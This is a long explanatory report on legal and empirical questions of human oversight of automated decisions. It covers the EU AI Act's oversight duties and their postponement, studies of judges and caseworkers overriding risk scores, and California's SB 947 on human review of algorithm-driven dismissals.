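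Article 14 also places the duty on the provider, who has less influence over automation bias than the deployer. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, but psychological research also traces automation bias to tiredness, workload, training and whether people have to answer for the result, and most of this depends on the deployer. For example, the provider has no say in whether a hiring company gives one recruiter 400 applications on a Friday afternoon. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should share the duty, since Article 26 already obliges them to provide training and support, but that article doesn't mention automation bias.

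The 2026 amendment weakened a related duty. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support the development of this "AI literacy", but they needn't guarantee any specific level of it in any individual. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that the old duty burdened smaller companies in particular. Article 26 will still require the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, but until it applies, only the weaker duty is in force.

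Even a strict reading would be hard to enforce, because a single decision rarely shows whether the overseer was biased. A recruiter who interviews an unsuitable applicant from the top of the list may have followed the ranking blindly, or read the CV closely and made an ordinary mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions and the system's records. Time stamps could be revealing, for example if they show that the recruiter approved 400 rankings in twelve minutes, or one every 1.8 seconds.

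### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor could examine oversight before anything goes wrong. The first is a checklist, which asks whether someone has told the overseer about the tendency to trust the system too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Companies know this kind of audit from other product rules, and it is cheap. But every answer can be "yes" in a company where nobody has ever disagreed with the system. The list also has no natural end and could go on to cover the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

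The other approach is to test real overseers. Researchers would have them monitor the system for a set time and record whether they notice faulty outputs, step in when they should, and override accurately. Researchers could also compare designs, for example by giving two groups of recruiters different explanations of the same ranking. This would measure what the Act is supposed to achieve, but Langer and colleagues warn that it is expensive and requires experts in psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from one setting may not hold in another, and it is unclear how often a company would have to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

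Measuring precisely how often the recruiter catches faulty rankings would take roughly 3,000 rankings or more. Suppose researchers hide 20 faulty rankings among 200, and the recruiter catches 14, or 70%. With so few faults, the recruiter's true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 46% and 88%. To estimate it to within about five percentage points, the researchers would need more than 300 faulty rankings, which means over 3,000 rankings in total if one in ten is faulty. They would also have to count the good rankings that the recruiter spoils, since someone who rejects everything will catch every fault. The results would cover only one recruiter and one version of the tool, and the law does not specify whether 70% is a pass.

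Some faults can't be included in such a test because people disagree about whether they are faults. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from earlier work by Langer and others. A provider states that its hiring tool selects every group at no less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The women's rate (30%) is 75% of the men's (40%), which is below the provider's limit. An overseer might call this unfair, or might point out that selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The provider's limit doesn't settle the matter, because the overseer has to protect the applicants' rights under EU non-discrimination law, which has relied on context more than on fixed percentages.

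An experiment can therefore show whether recruiters notice technical errors, such as the tool misreading a date or confusing two applicants, and whether they notice the 75%. Whether they are right to act on the 75% is partly an ethical question, and researchers can't score the answer without first deciding what counts as fair.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment where a checklist gives no clear result. It might also make sense to divide the methods between provider and employer. A provider that sells one tool to hundreds of employers can spread the cost of a large experiment. Each employer could then use a checklist and its own records to show that its recruiters work under conditions similar to those in the test. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and small companies would remain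 unsure whether theirs did.

### The draft standard

Under EU product law, much of the detail comes from technical standards. If the EU officially recognises a standard and a company follows it, authorities presume that the company complies with the matching legal requirements. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards for the AI Act, so a technical committee may end up deciding what "effective oversight" means in practice. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standard to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that it can change as the evidence does. They admit that industry interests may capture the process.

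The draft standard on human oversight has a new number, which makes older documents confusing. In December 2025 the Spanish AI supervisory agency AESIA (2025) published guidance on human oversight to help companies until the standards were ready. It referred them to a draft called prEN 18229-1, which was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, when CEN and CENELEC sent their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) to their members for comment under that number, it covered only logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. Human oversight is now covered by a separate draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, published that draft as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October.

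The new draft covers three kinds of oversight: reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It addresses how quickly a person has to react and what to do when no human could intervene in time. According to the contents list from DIN, it treats "disregard", "override" and "reverse" as separate functions. For biometric identification, it covers technical means of blocking unreviewed matches and ways to keep reviewers independent of each other.

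Its section on automation bias has one clause on awareness of the bias and another on testing for it. The Act mentions only awareness. If the final standard requires a serious test, providers who want the legal presumption will have to do more than display a warning. If it accepts a questionnaire, compliance will largely follow the checklist approach. Companies may also ignore the standard and prove compliance another way.

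### The postponement

The July 2026 amendment is part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that also contains the unfinished proposal to rewrite GDPR Article 22. The legislature passed the package's AI part separately, and it is already law. The high-risk requirements, including Articles 14 and 26, will apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) to AI in regulated products.

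Many systems will have longer than that. The requirements will cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, and selling a single unit in time is enough to exempt the whole model. If the provider of the hiring tool sells the first copy in November 2027, it may still sell the same version in 2031, even if recruiters can't override the ranking. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For everyone else, a lot will depend on which software updates count as significant.

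The Commission proposed the amendment. According to the preamble, standards, guidance and the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules were all late, and keeping the old date would have increased companies' costs unjustifiably. The lawmakers maintain that the changes don't reduce the level of protection. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote of 16 June, likewise describes them as support for companies that leaves the law's main provisions in place.

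Critics reply that people already live with the risks. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a paper by Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines, argues that safeguards must apply immediately because AI systems now influence diagnosis and treatment. The argument is about medical devices, but it applies equally to hiring and credit.

The official reasons are good ones for providers, since it is wasteful to redesign a product for a requirement whose details nobody has settled. They explain less well why deployers also need until the end of 2027. An employer needs no technical standard to choose a competent recruiter, provide some training and let that person disagree with the software. A deployer's overseer does depend on some functions that the provider hasn't had to build yet, such as the stop button, but the training hardly depends on them.

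### Do medical devices keep the duty?

Medical devices caused a separate dispute. A device that contains AI generally has to meet both the AI Act's high-risk requirements and the EU's device laws, which require an assessment of its safety and performance. *AI in Medicine*, from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, reports that industry increasingly criticises this overlap as duplication.

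The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of its Annex I, which include medical devices. They mostly don't apply directly to products in Section B, where the law for each sector has to supply its own rules on AI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), issued on 16 December to reform the device laws, would move medical devices to Section B.

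MedTech Europe, the trade association for device makers, supports the move. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that a second procedure for the AI component would not add "a single meaningful patient safety check". It gives the example of a continuous glucose monitor, where the risk from the software can't be separated from that of the device. It also says that AI-enabled devices would remain fully subject to the relevant requirements of the AI Act, including those on human oversight.

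That last claim is too strong. The law firm Simmons & Simmons explains in *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* that products in Section B are exempt from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission passes a further act applying them. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, expects the Commission to carry over significant parts of the requirements, but notes that under the proposal the Commission "may" do so. Medical Device Network quotes Gilbert, an expert who researches the subject with lawyers close to the industry. Gilbert considers the Article 14 requirements completely necessary for medical devices and warns against leaving such rules in a "prolonged hiatus".

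Lawmakers handled machinery more carefully. The July amendment moved machinery to Section B, but it obliges the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A similar obligation for medical devices would answer much of the criticism, since patients would keep the protection and manufacturers would follow a single set of rules.

In the negotiations on the July amendment, the Parliament wanted to integrate the AI requirements fully into each sector's laws, while the Council wanted both sets of rules to continue side by side. MedTech Europe reported in May 2026 that the Council's position had won. Medical devices therefore stay in Section A for now. As a compromise, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit AI Act requirements because a sector's own law protects people at least as well. Article 14 is among the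 requirements it may limit.

As the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected, the argument has continued in the reform of the device laws. The Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but the reform isn't law yet. In early December 2026 the TÜV-Verband, which represents German technical inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such tests, and MedTech Europe's members would save money without them.

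Both sides have argued mainly about what manufacturers must build, and much less about hospitals' duties. As Hogan Lovells describes the proposal, the Commission would take into account the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Section 2 includes Article 14, but a hospital's duty to assign a competent person with the authority to overrule the device comes from Article 26, which is in Section 3. The Commission could therefore copy all of Article 14 into device law and hospitals would still lose that duty under the AI Act, a gap that also exists in the transfer of machinery.

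## Courts and public agencies: do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Article 14 of the AI Act assumes that a competent person with the right tools will notice when a system goes wrong. Courts, police forces and welfare agencies have relied on such people for years, and researchers have measured how well some of them do. Most of the systems in these studies are simple scoring tools, far less capable than current AI models, but the studies show how officials treat a machine's advice when someone's liberty, children or income depends on it.

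### Green's argument against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents that prescribe human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. They include the GDPR and similar texts from countries such as Kenya and Brazil. Fourteen documents stress that officials must keep their discretion. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases at federal agencies. The remaining seven demand "meaningful" human input, as Washington State does for important decisions based on face recognition. Green found the documents by searching, so the counts aren't evidence of how common each approach is worldwide.

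Green argues that people can't do what these policies require. A ban on solely automated decisions changes little in criminal justice or child welfare, where an official usually makes the final decision anyway. Discretion helps only if officials can tell good advice from bad, and in most of the experiments Green cites, they couldn't. Policies that call for meaningful input require the reviewer to understand the system, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

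Green concludes from this that the policies do harm, because they let an agency adopt a tool that nobody would trust on its own and shift the blame to front-line staff when something goes wrong. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong face recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers who used it, with the chief citing "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies mainly responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

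Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court judgment. The court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts rearrest, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular. The score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so courts have no reason to use it if it may not change any.

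The second part of the argument depends heavily on the first. If reviewers caught most errors, an agency could reasonably use a tool it wouldn't trust on its own. Green replies that even perfect review would help legitimise unjust tools, such as systems that expand surveillance. That may be true, but the objection is to the tools themselves and would apply whether or not anyone reviewed their output.

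### Judges who overrule risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial, must pay bail first, or has to stay in jail. Many courts give the judge a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that used one version of its tool from 2016 to early 2020. A judge may overrule the score because it seems wrong about this defendant, or because the judge wants to release more people in general than the tool's designers did. To measure predictive skill separately from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 800 of 1,000 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court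 had released the 800 with the lowest scores instead:

effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among the 800 the judge released − misconduct rate among the 800 with the lowest scores

A positive number means that the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate. This number is hard to calculate because the judge kept some of the 800 lowest scorers in jail, where they could not miss a court date. But the city assigns judges to cases more or less at random, and lenient judges release many people whom strict judges would detain. The researchers therefore used the outcomes of lenient judges' cases to estimate how the detained people would have behaved if released.

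On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 19 additional defendants out of 800. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people,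 with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

This is a problem for regulators who judge a reviewer by the number of overrides. Green notes that European and British guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the machine too often. In this city, a regulator using that test would have learned almost nothing about which judges were adding something useful.

How much misconduct a city should accept to keep untried people out of jail is an ethical question, much like the bank's threshold for refusing a loan. The researchers set it aside by holding the release rate fixed, so the study doesn't show that any judge released too many or too few people.

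A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a more favourable picture of human judgement. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes it as the first field trial of its kind. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from 1,891 cases. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history. Seeing it reduced the share of cases in which the judge departed from the tool's recommendation from 30% to about 25%, but didn't change the judge's error rate. The tool alone did worse than the judge, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended. A large language model also did worse, though a result from 2024 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

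The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Wisconsin comparison didn't hold the release rate fixed, and the tool was stricter than the judge. In the cases the judge decided without it, the tool recommended cash bail about 36% of the time, while the judge imposed it 25% of the time. Most defendants don't commit new offences, so a stricter rule tends to make more mistakes of this kind even if its predictions are equally good. The strictness came from a local formula that turns the scores into a recommendation and reflects how much misbehaviour the county will tolerate. When the judge disagreed with the tool, he or she may have been rejecting that value judgement and not the prediction.

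In a newer trial in Utah, judges were stricter than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases in four counties, which judges decided from written files without a hearing. When the tool recommended release and the judges saw the recommendation, they still demanded cash bail in about 72% of cases, compared with about 80% of comparable cases where they didn't see it. The advice therefore had some influence, but judges usually overrode it when it favoured release. Rearrest counts can't show whether the judges or the tool were right, because nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved without it.

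Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but not whether bail would make a difference. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% risk of rearrest if released without bail. Bail would reduce the first defendant's risk to 10% but leave the second's at 30%. They have the same score, but the judge has a reason to impose bail only on the first. A judge who treated them differently could be right in both cases, but would look inconsistent in a study that measured agreement with the score.

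Recommendations can also affect judges' decisions without changing their view of the defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. The results are consistent with the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may find it easier to defend a release that went wrong if the official tool had recommended it.

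Public scrutiny may not make judges use the tool more carefully. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, shortly before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Afterwards they returned to their usual behaviour, and misconduct hardly changed throughout. Elections are a crude form of scrutiny, though, because voters hear about released defendants who commit crimes but rarely about detained defendants who wouldn't have.

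### Face matches, job seekers and children at risk

Police in London provide a clearer example of automation bias. During trials of live face recognition, officers had to judge whether the computer had found the right person. According to 2020 research by Fussey and Murray, which Green cites, they judged matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. If 20 out of 100 matches had been right, the officers would have accepted about 60. The system was an early one, and newer software may produce fewer false matches, but this wouldn't make officers better at recognising the false ones.

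The clerks in Polish job centres rarely changed the category that the computer gave a job seeker. As with the lenders who followed SCHUFA's scores, this alone doesn't show whether the clerks examined each case, but their heavy workloads and reluctant managers make it unlikely that they did.

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. People call to report possible abuse or neglect, and a screener decides whether to send someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. A technical fault made some scores wrong. For instance, the software sometimes read a zero where the records showed earlier contact with the authorities. The fault gave researchers a rare chance to study how screeners respond to false scores, because no ethics board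 would have allowed them to show such scores on purpose in real cases of suspected abuse.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction and recalculated what the scores should have been. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases where the recalculated score was higher, and in about 30% of the others. Had they followed the tool blindly, they would have treated reports with the same displayed score alike. The investigators' findings suggest that the screeners were right to treat the two groups differently. After visiting the family, investigators opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

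The screeners were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They did so mainly at the top of the scale, where the tool marked reports for mandatory investigation and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to reject one. They were somewhat more willing to reject these reports when the tool was wrong, but they still sent an investigator for 57% of the reports marked by mistake, compared with 66% of all marked reports.

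Green mentions the Allegheny study but gives it little weight against the larger number of negative results. It deserves more, because it covered trained staff working on real cases, and many of their decisions could be checked against a later visit. The screeners also hadn't simply ignored the tool, since their decisions followed the correct scores more closely after its introduction, although the share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

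### The European Commission's experiment

Lawmakers also expect human reviewers to stop discrimination. The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested this with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). To give the professionals' decisions real consequences, the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which served as the "job", and decided how much of a loan they would repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well.

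One type of model used the applicants' gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The other, "fair" type left both out. Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, with advice from a discriminatory model, from a fair one, or with no advice. The researchers told the participants which type of model they had and that they could ignore its advice. The participants earned more if they picked applicants who calculated well or repaid a lot.

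Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Advice from the discriminatory models influenced them as much as advice from the fair ones. They also rated the two types as equally fair, even though the researchers had told them that only one was designed to avoid discrimination.

Participants chose Italians less often with advice from a discriminatory model than without AI. On their own, they tended to favour women, and both types of model reduced this tendency. Among male participants, the fair models removed the preference for women, and the discriminatory models turned it into a preference for men. Participants' own preferences still influenced their choices in every group. German participants were biased against Italian applicants without AI, and the fair model didn't change that. A biased reviewer can therefore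 undo some of the benefit of a fair system.

The AI didn't help the participants choose better performers either. Bankers picked borrowers who repaid about 109 points on average, with or without AI. If they had always followed the advice, they would have received 120 points with the discriminatory models and 115 with the fair ones. The models' advantage may be smaller in reality, because the researchers didn't test them on a separate group of applicants. If the five-point difference between the two types of model is real, it is the performance lost by ignoring gender and nationality. EU law requires lenders and employers to accept that loss, and a reviewer who looks only at performance would wrongly prefer the discriminatory models.

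The experiment has limits as a test of oversight. The task was adding numbers rather than a real job, and nobody's career depended on the result. The payments also rewarded participants for choosing the strongest applicant, not for preventing discrimination, though real employers have similar incentives. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of challenging its norms, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that authorities should check the final decisions after human review instead of testing only the AI.

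### What separates the successes from the failures

The Allegheny screeners could check the score against the call they had heard and the same records from which the software had drawn its faulty data. If the tool had missed a family's earlier contact with the authorities, they could find it. An officer who compares two images of a face has little information that the software lacks. Independent information may be the most useful thing an agency can give reviewers, and they don't get it from a screen that shows only the system's summary.

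Extra information is not enough, because the mid-Atlantic judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, and most of them used it badly. Their task was harder in one respect, since a screener can verify whether a family has a record, but a judge can't verify whether a defendant will come to court in three months. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a similar distinction between diagnosing a present fact and predicting behaviour. This distinction suggests that agencies should ask reviewers to look for wrong or missing facts, and should be more sceptical when a reviewer only has a different feeling about the future.

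Independent information helps reviewers only if they have time to read it. De-Arteaga and colleagues list time to inspect the records among the likely reasons for the good results, and they also mention experience. The Allegheny screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and nobody knows whether screeners hired later would do as well. An agency could preserve the skill by having staff decide some cases without the score, although this would make those decisions somewhat less accurate if the score is good.

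Feedback is the condition that public agencies most often fail to provide. Judges will probably hear about it if they release a dangerous person, but they never find out that they detained a harmless one, because a person in jail can't prove that they would have come to court. Judges who learn only from the cases they hear about may become too strict, which would fit the way the weaker judges reacted to a single violent case. They would learn better from statistics comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who received similar cases. The child-welfare agency learns more from its investigations, but it too gets little information about families it decides not to visit.

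Reviewers also need authority to correct mistakes, and many of the Polish clerks lacked it. Bail judges have full authority, yet most of those in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm. Unskilled reviewers can use their authority to add new mistakes, so a rule that grants it without also providing information, time and feedback may make decisions worse.

### Justify the tool first, or repair the review?

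Green wants to replace the general trust in human oversight with "institutional oversight", which would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable before using it. Green would forbid some uses, including face recognition by the police, however accurate they are. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would rely mainly on the algorithm, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide without it.

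An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would need evidence that the combination is an improvement. Developers would first test the combination on ordinary people in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then on the officials who would use it. After the launch, the agency would have to keep monitoring overrides for problems such as racial disparities.

The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The departments have to publish a report on the technology, and the council discusses it at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, as they already do for new regulations.

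This procedure places responsibility with the people who make the important choices. A council can ask why the county's formula recommends bail for so many people, a pattern that a judge with forty files to read can't change. It also lets the public debate the ethical part of a decision before anyone applies it. But a council has no special ability to judge statistical evidence and might approve a bad tool because it saves money. The procedure also can't help a person whose file contains a mistake. That person still needs someone to look at the file, so Green's proposal can't fully replace individual review, and Green doesn't want simply to remove it.

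Other researchers, including Johann Laux, would rather fix human review. Laux co-wrote the earlier proposals for an independent overseer and for measures against automation bias that work in practice. These researchers attribute the bad results to agencies appointing reviewers and then neglecting them, and they think the law should set better conditions for review. Angelova and colleagues likewise want to find out how to teach judges what the most skilled ones do and, where this fails, how to constrain the least skilled.

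Evidence supports some ways of improving human review. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Green also thinks it is worth testing whether officials should justify overrides in writing, but doubts that such measures can fully solve the problem, because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. This objection is strong for bail judges but weaker for the Allegheny screeners, who didn't need to predict better than the tool in general and only had to notice when it had got the facts wrong.

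Both camps want evidence that a reviewer makes a difference. They disagree mainly about what an agency may do while that evidence is missing. Green would make the agency wait and, in most cases, let people decide without the algorithm. Those who would repair human review would let the agency use the algorithm while it improves the conditions for reviewers.

Waiting to adopt a tool is safer only if people decide reasonably well without it, which seems to vary by place. In Dane County the judge did better than the tool, so the county would have lost little by waiting. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating release decisions would substantially reduce misconduct, so waiting there could have done real harm. An agency can't tell from another county's trial which situation it is in, but it could find out by running its own trial like Dane County's, which withheld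 the score in randomly chosen cases and left every decision to a judge.

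## Hiring, discipline and dismissal: workplace laws in California, Colorado and the EU

Managers increasingly use software to rank job applicants, set schedules, track performance and flag employees for discipline. The employer usually chooses the software, sets the targets and appoints the person who checks the result. California's legislature has twice passed a "No Robo Bosses Act", written by Senator Jerry McNerney, to regulate that check. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, in October 2025 but signed the second, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. The new law applies from 1 July 2027.

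*SB 947* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, illustrates the problem with the case of a man named Diallo. A laid-off manager had failed to renew Diallo's contract in a new computer system, so the system treated him as dismissed. It locked him out of his accounts, and staff escorted him from the building. His current manager couldn't stop the process. The company took three weeks to find the cause, and Diallo lost three weeks' pay.

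### From the veto to the second bill

The California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025) would have made employers warn staff at least 30 days before introducing software that helps decide matters such as pay, hours or promotion. Employers would also have had to tell job applicants if software would help choose among them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), Newsom wrote that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to its ban on using customer ratings as the main input, because ratings can help reward good employees, and he wanted to see how well the state privacy agency's new rules worked before adding a law.

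In February 2026, McNerney introduced SB 947, which dropped the advance notices but was otherwise stricter than the bill Newsom had vetoed. Legislators spent the next six months narrowing it.

| | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 as introduced | SB 947 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | Staff and job applicants | None | None |
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only |
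| When a person must review a dismissal | Employer relies "primarily" on the system | System "assists" the decision | Employer relies "primarily" on the system |
| What the reviewer must do | Review the output and other relevant information, if any | Conduct an independent investigation | Corroborate the decision with the system's data or other information |
| Output that the employer can't corroborate | No rule | Employer may not use it | Employer may not use it |
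| Customer ratings as main input | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Can workers sue under the act? | No | Yes | No |

By June, the review applied only where an employer relied primarily on the system, and workers had lost the right to sue. The last amendments, on 21 August, dropped contractors and the independent investigation from the bill, as the marked-up text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows. They also removed what remained of a general ban on using software to predict workers' behaviour. In return, workers gained a rule that puts the burden of proof on the employer. LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) records the final vote on 31 August.

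### Can the reviewer rely on the system's own data?

Published accounts of the law differ on what a human reviewer must examine. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm CDF Labor Law, says a manager "will need to review" evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. That would require the manager to look beyond the software's output.

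The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), is less strict and makes evidence from outside the system optional. The employer must direct a human to corroborate the decision using data "collected or used to produce" the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", which "may include" the evaluations, files and interviews. A reviewer probably can't just reread the score, since the score is itself the output, but may check it against the records the software used to calculate it.

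Senator Jerry McNerney's announcements show the change. In February, his office's *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* announced "human oversight and independent verification". Its later *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* omitted the word "independent".

SB 7, the vetoed bill, would have required the reviewer to look at any other relevant information. But it attached no consequence to what the reviewer found, so an employer could have read a glowing evaluation and still dismissed the worker based on the score. SB 947 allows the check to rest on less evidence but forbids the employer to use the output if the check fails.

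### A dismissal in a warehouse

Suppose a packer in a California warehouse handles 13,120 items in 160 hours. The software calculates a rate of 82 items an hour, compares it with a target of 90 and recommends dismissal. A conveyor belt stood still for 32 of those hours, but the software counts them because it has no data on the stoppage. In the remaining 128 hours, the packer handled 102.5 items an hour, which is above the target.

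If the software sends the dismissal letter by itself, the employer has relied "solely" on the software, which the law forbids. If a supervisor makes the decision mainly because of the software's score, the employer has relied "primarily" on the software and must have a person corroborate the decision.

The reviewer might open the scanning records, divide 13,120 by 160 and get 82. On a literal reading, this could satisfy the law, because the reviewer has used the data behind the score and the figure is correct. But the reviewer has only confirmed the software's arithmetic. To find out about the conveyor belt, the reviewer would need to look at the maintenance log or ask the packer, and the law requires neither. The Allegheny child-welfare screeners caught wrong scores partly because they could compare them with their own information.

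A reviewer who does learn about the belt has to reject the score. The law covers output that is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", and a rate of 82 is misleading here even though the arithmetic is right. The employer then can't use the score to discipline or dismiss the packer. The same applies if the reviewer can't corroborate the score, for example because nobody kept the scanning records.

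SB 947 takes away one basis for dismissing the packer but doesn't require the employer to have a good reason. Employment in California is generally "at will", which means an employer can end it without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't unlawful. The supervisor could still dismiss the packer over lateness or a customer's complaint.

The law also requires only that the reviewer be "a human". It doesn't require training, time or authority, and it doesn't stop the supervisor who wants the dismissal from doing the review. Article 26 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, will require competence, training and authority.

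If the reviewer corroborates the score, the employer must give the packer a separate plain-language written notice when it tells them of the dismissal. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, name a person to contact, and mention the ban on retaliation. The packer can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data. As introduced, the bill would have given them a copy of the most recent 12 months of data and the reviewer's corroborating evidence. A copy of the scanning records would show long gaps on particular days, which the packer could match to the stoppages, whereas a description might mention only the average.

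The packer has no right to appeal. An earlier version of SB 7 included that right, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7* (2025). Someone who had no part in the original decision would have had to respond to the appeal within 14 business days, and a worker who won would have got the job back. Legislators removed the right to appeal before they passed SB 7, and SB 947 never contained it.

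An employer could also try to avoid the review by claiming that the score was only one factor among several, not the primary one. The law doesn't define "primarily". If the supervisor writes "82 items an hour, poor attitude, two late arrivals", a labour inspector would have to work out which mattered most. The new burden of proof helps, because once someone has shown that the employer used a system, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on it or that it followed the rules. But the clause has a drafting flaw. It applies once a system "was used to make a disciplinary or deactivation decision" and doesn't mention termination, so an employer might argue that it doesn't cover the packer's dismissal.

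Only the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law, and public prosecutors can bring a case. GovBuddy's summary of the law states that workers can sue, but the text on the same page gives them no such right. The Commissioner can order temporary relief, and a court can award damages, but the fixed penalty is only $500 per violation. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports that an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in roughly a year. If a Californian warehouse did the same and each dismissal broke the law once, the penalties would total about $150,000. A large company could easily pay that, so the law's deterrent effect depends largely on whether officials also seek damages and court orders.

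### What the unions wanted

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored both bills, argued that employers were letting software make decisions that cost people their income. In the Senate committee's analysis, the federation cites a survey in which 60% of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and 20% of those, which would be about 12% of all managers, let it make final decisions without human input. The survey came from ResumeBuilder, a commercial website, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

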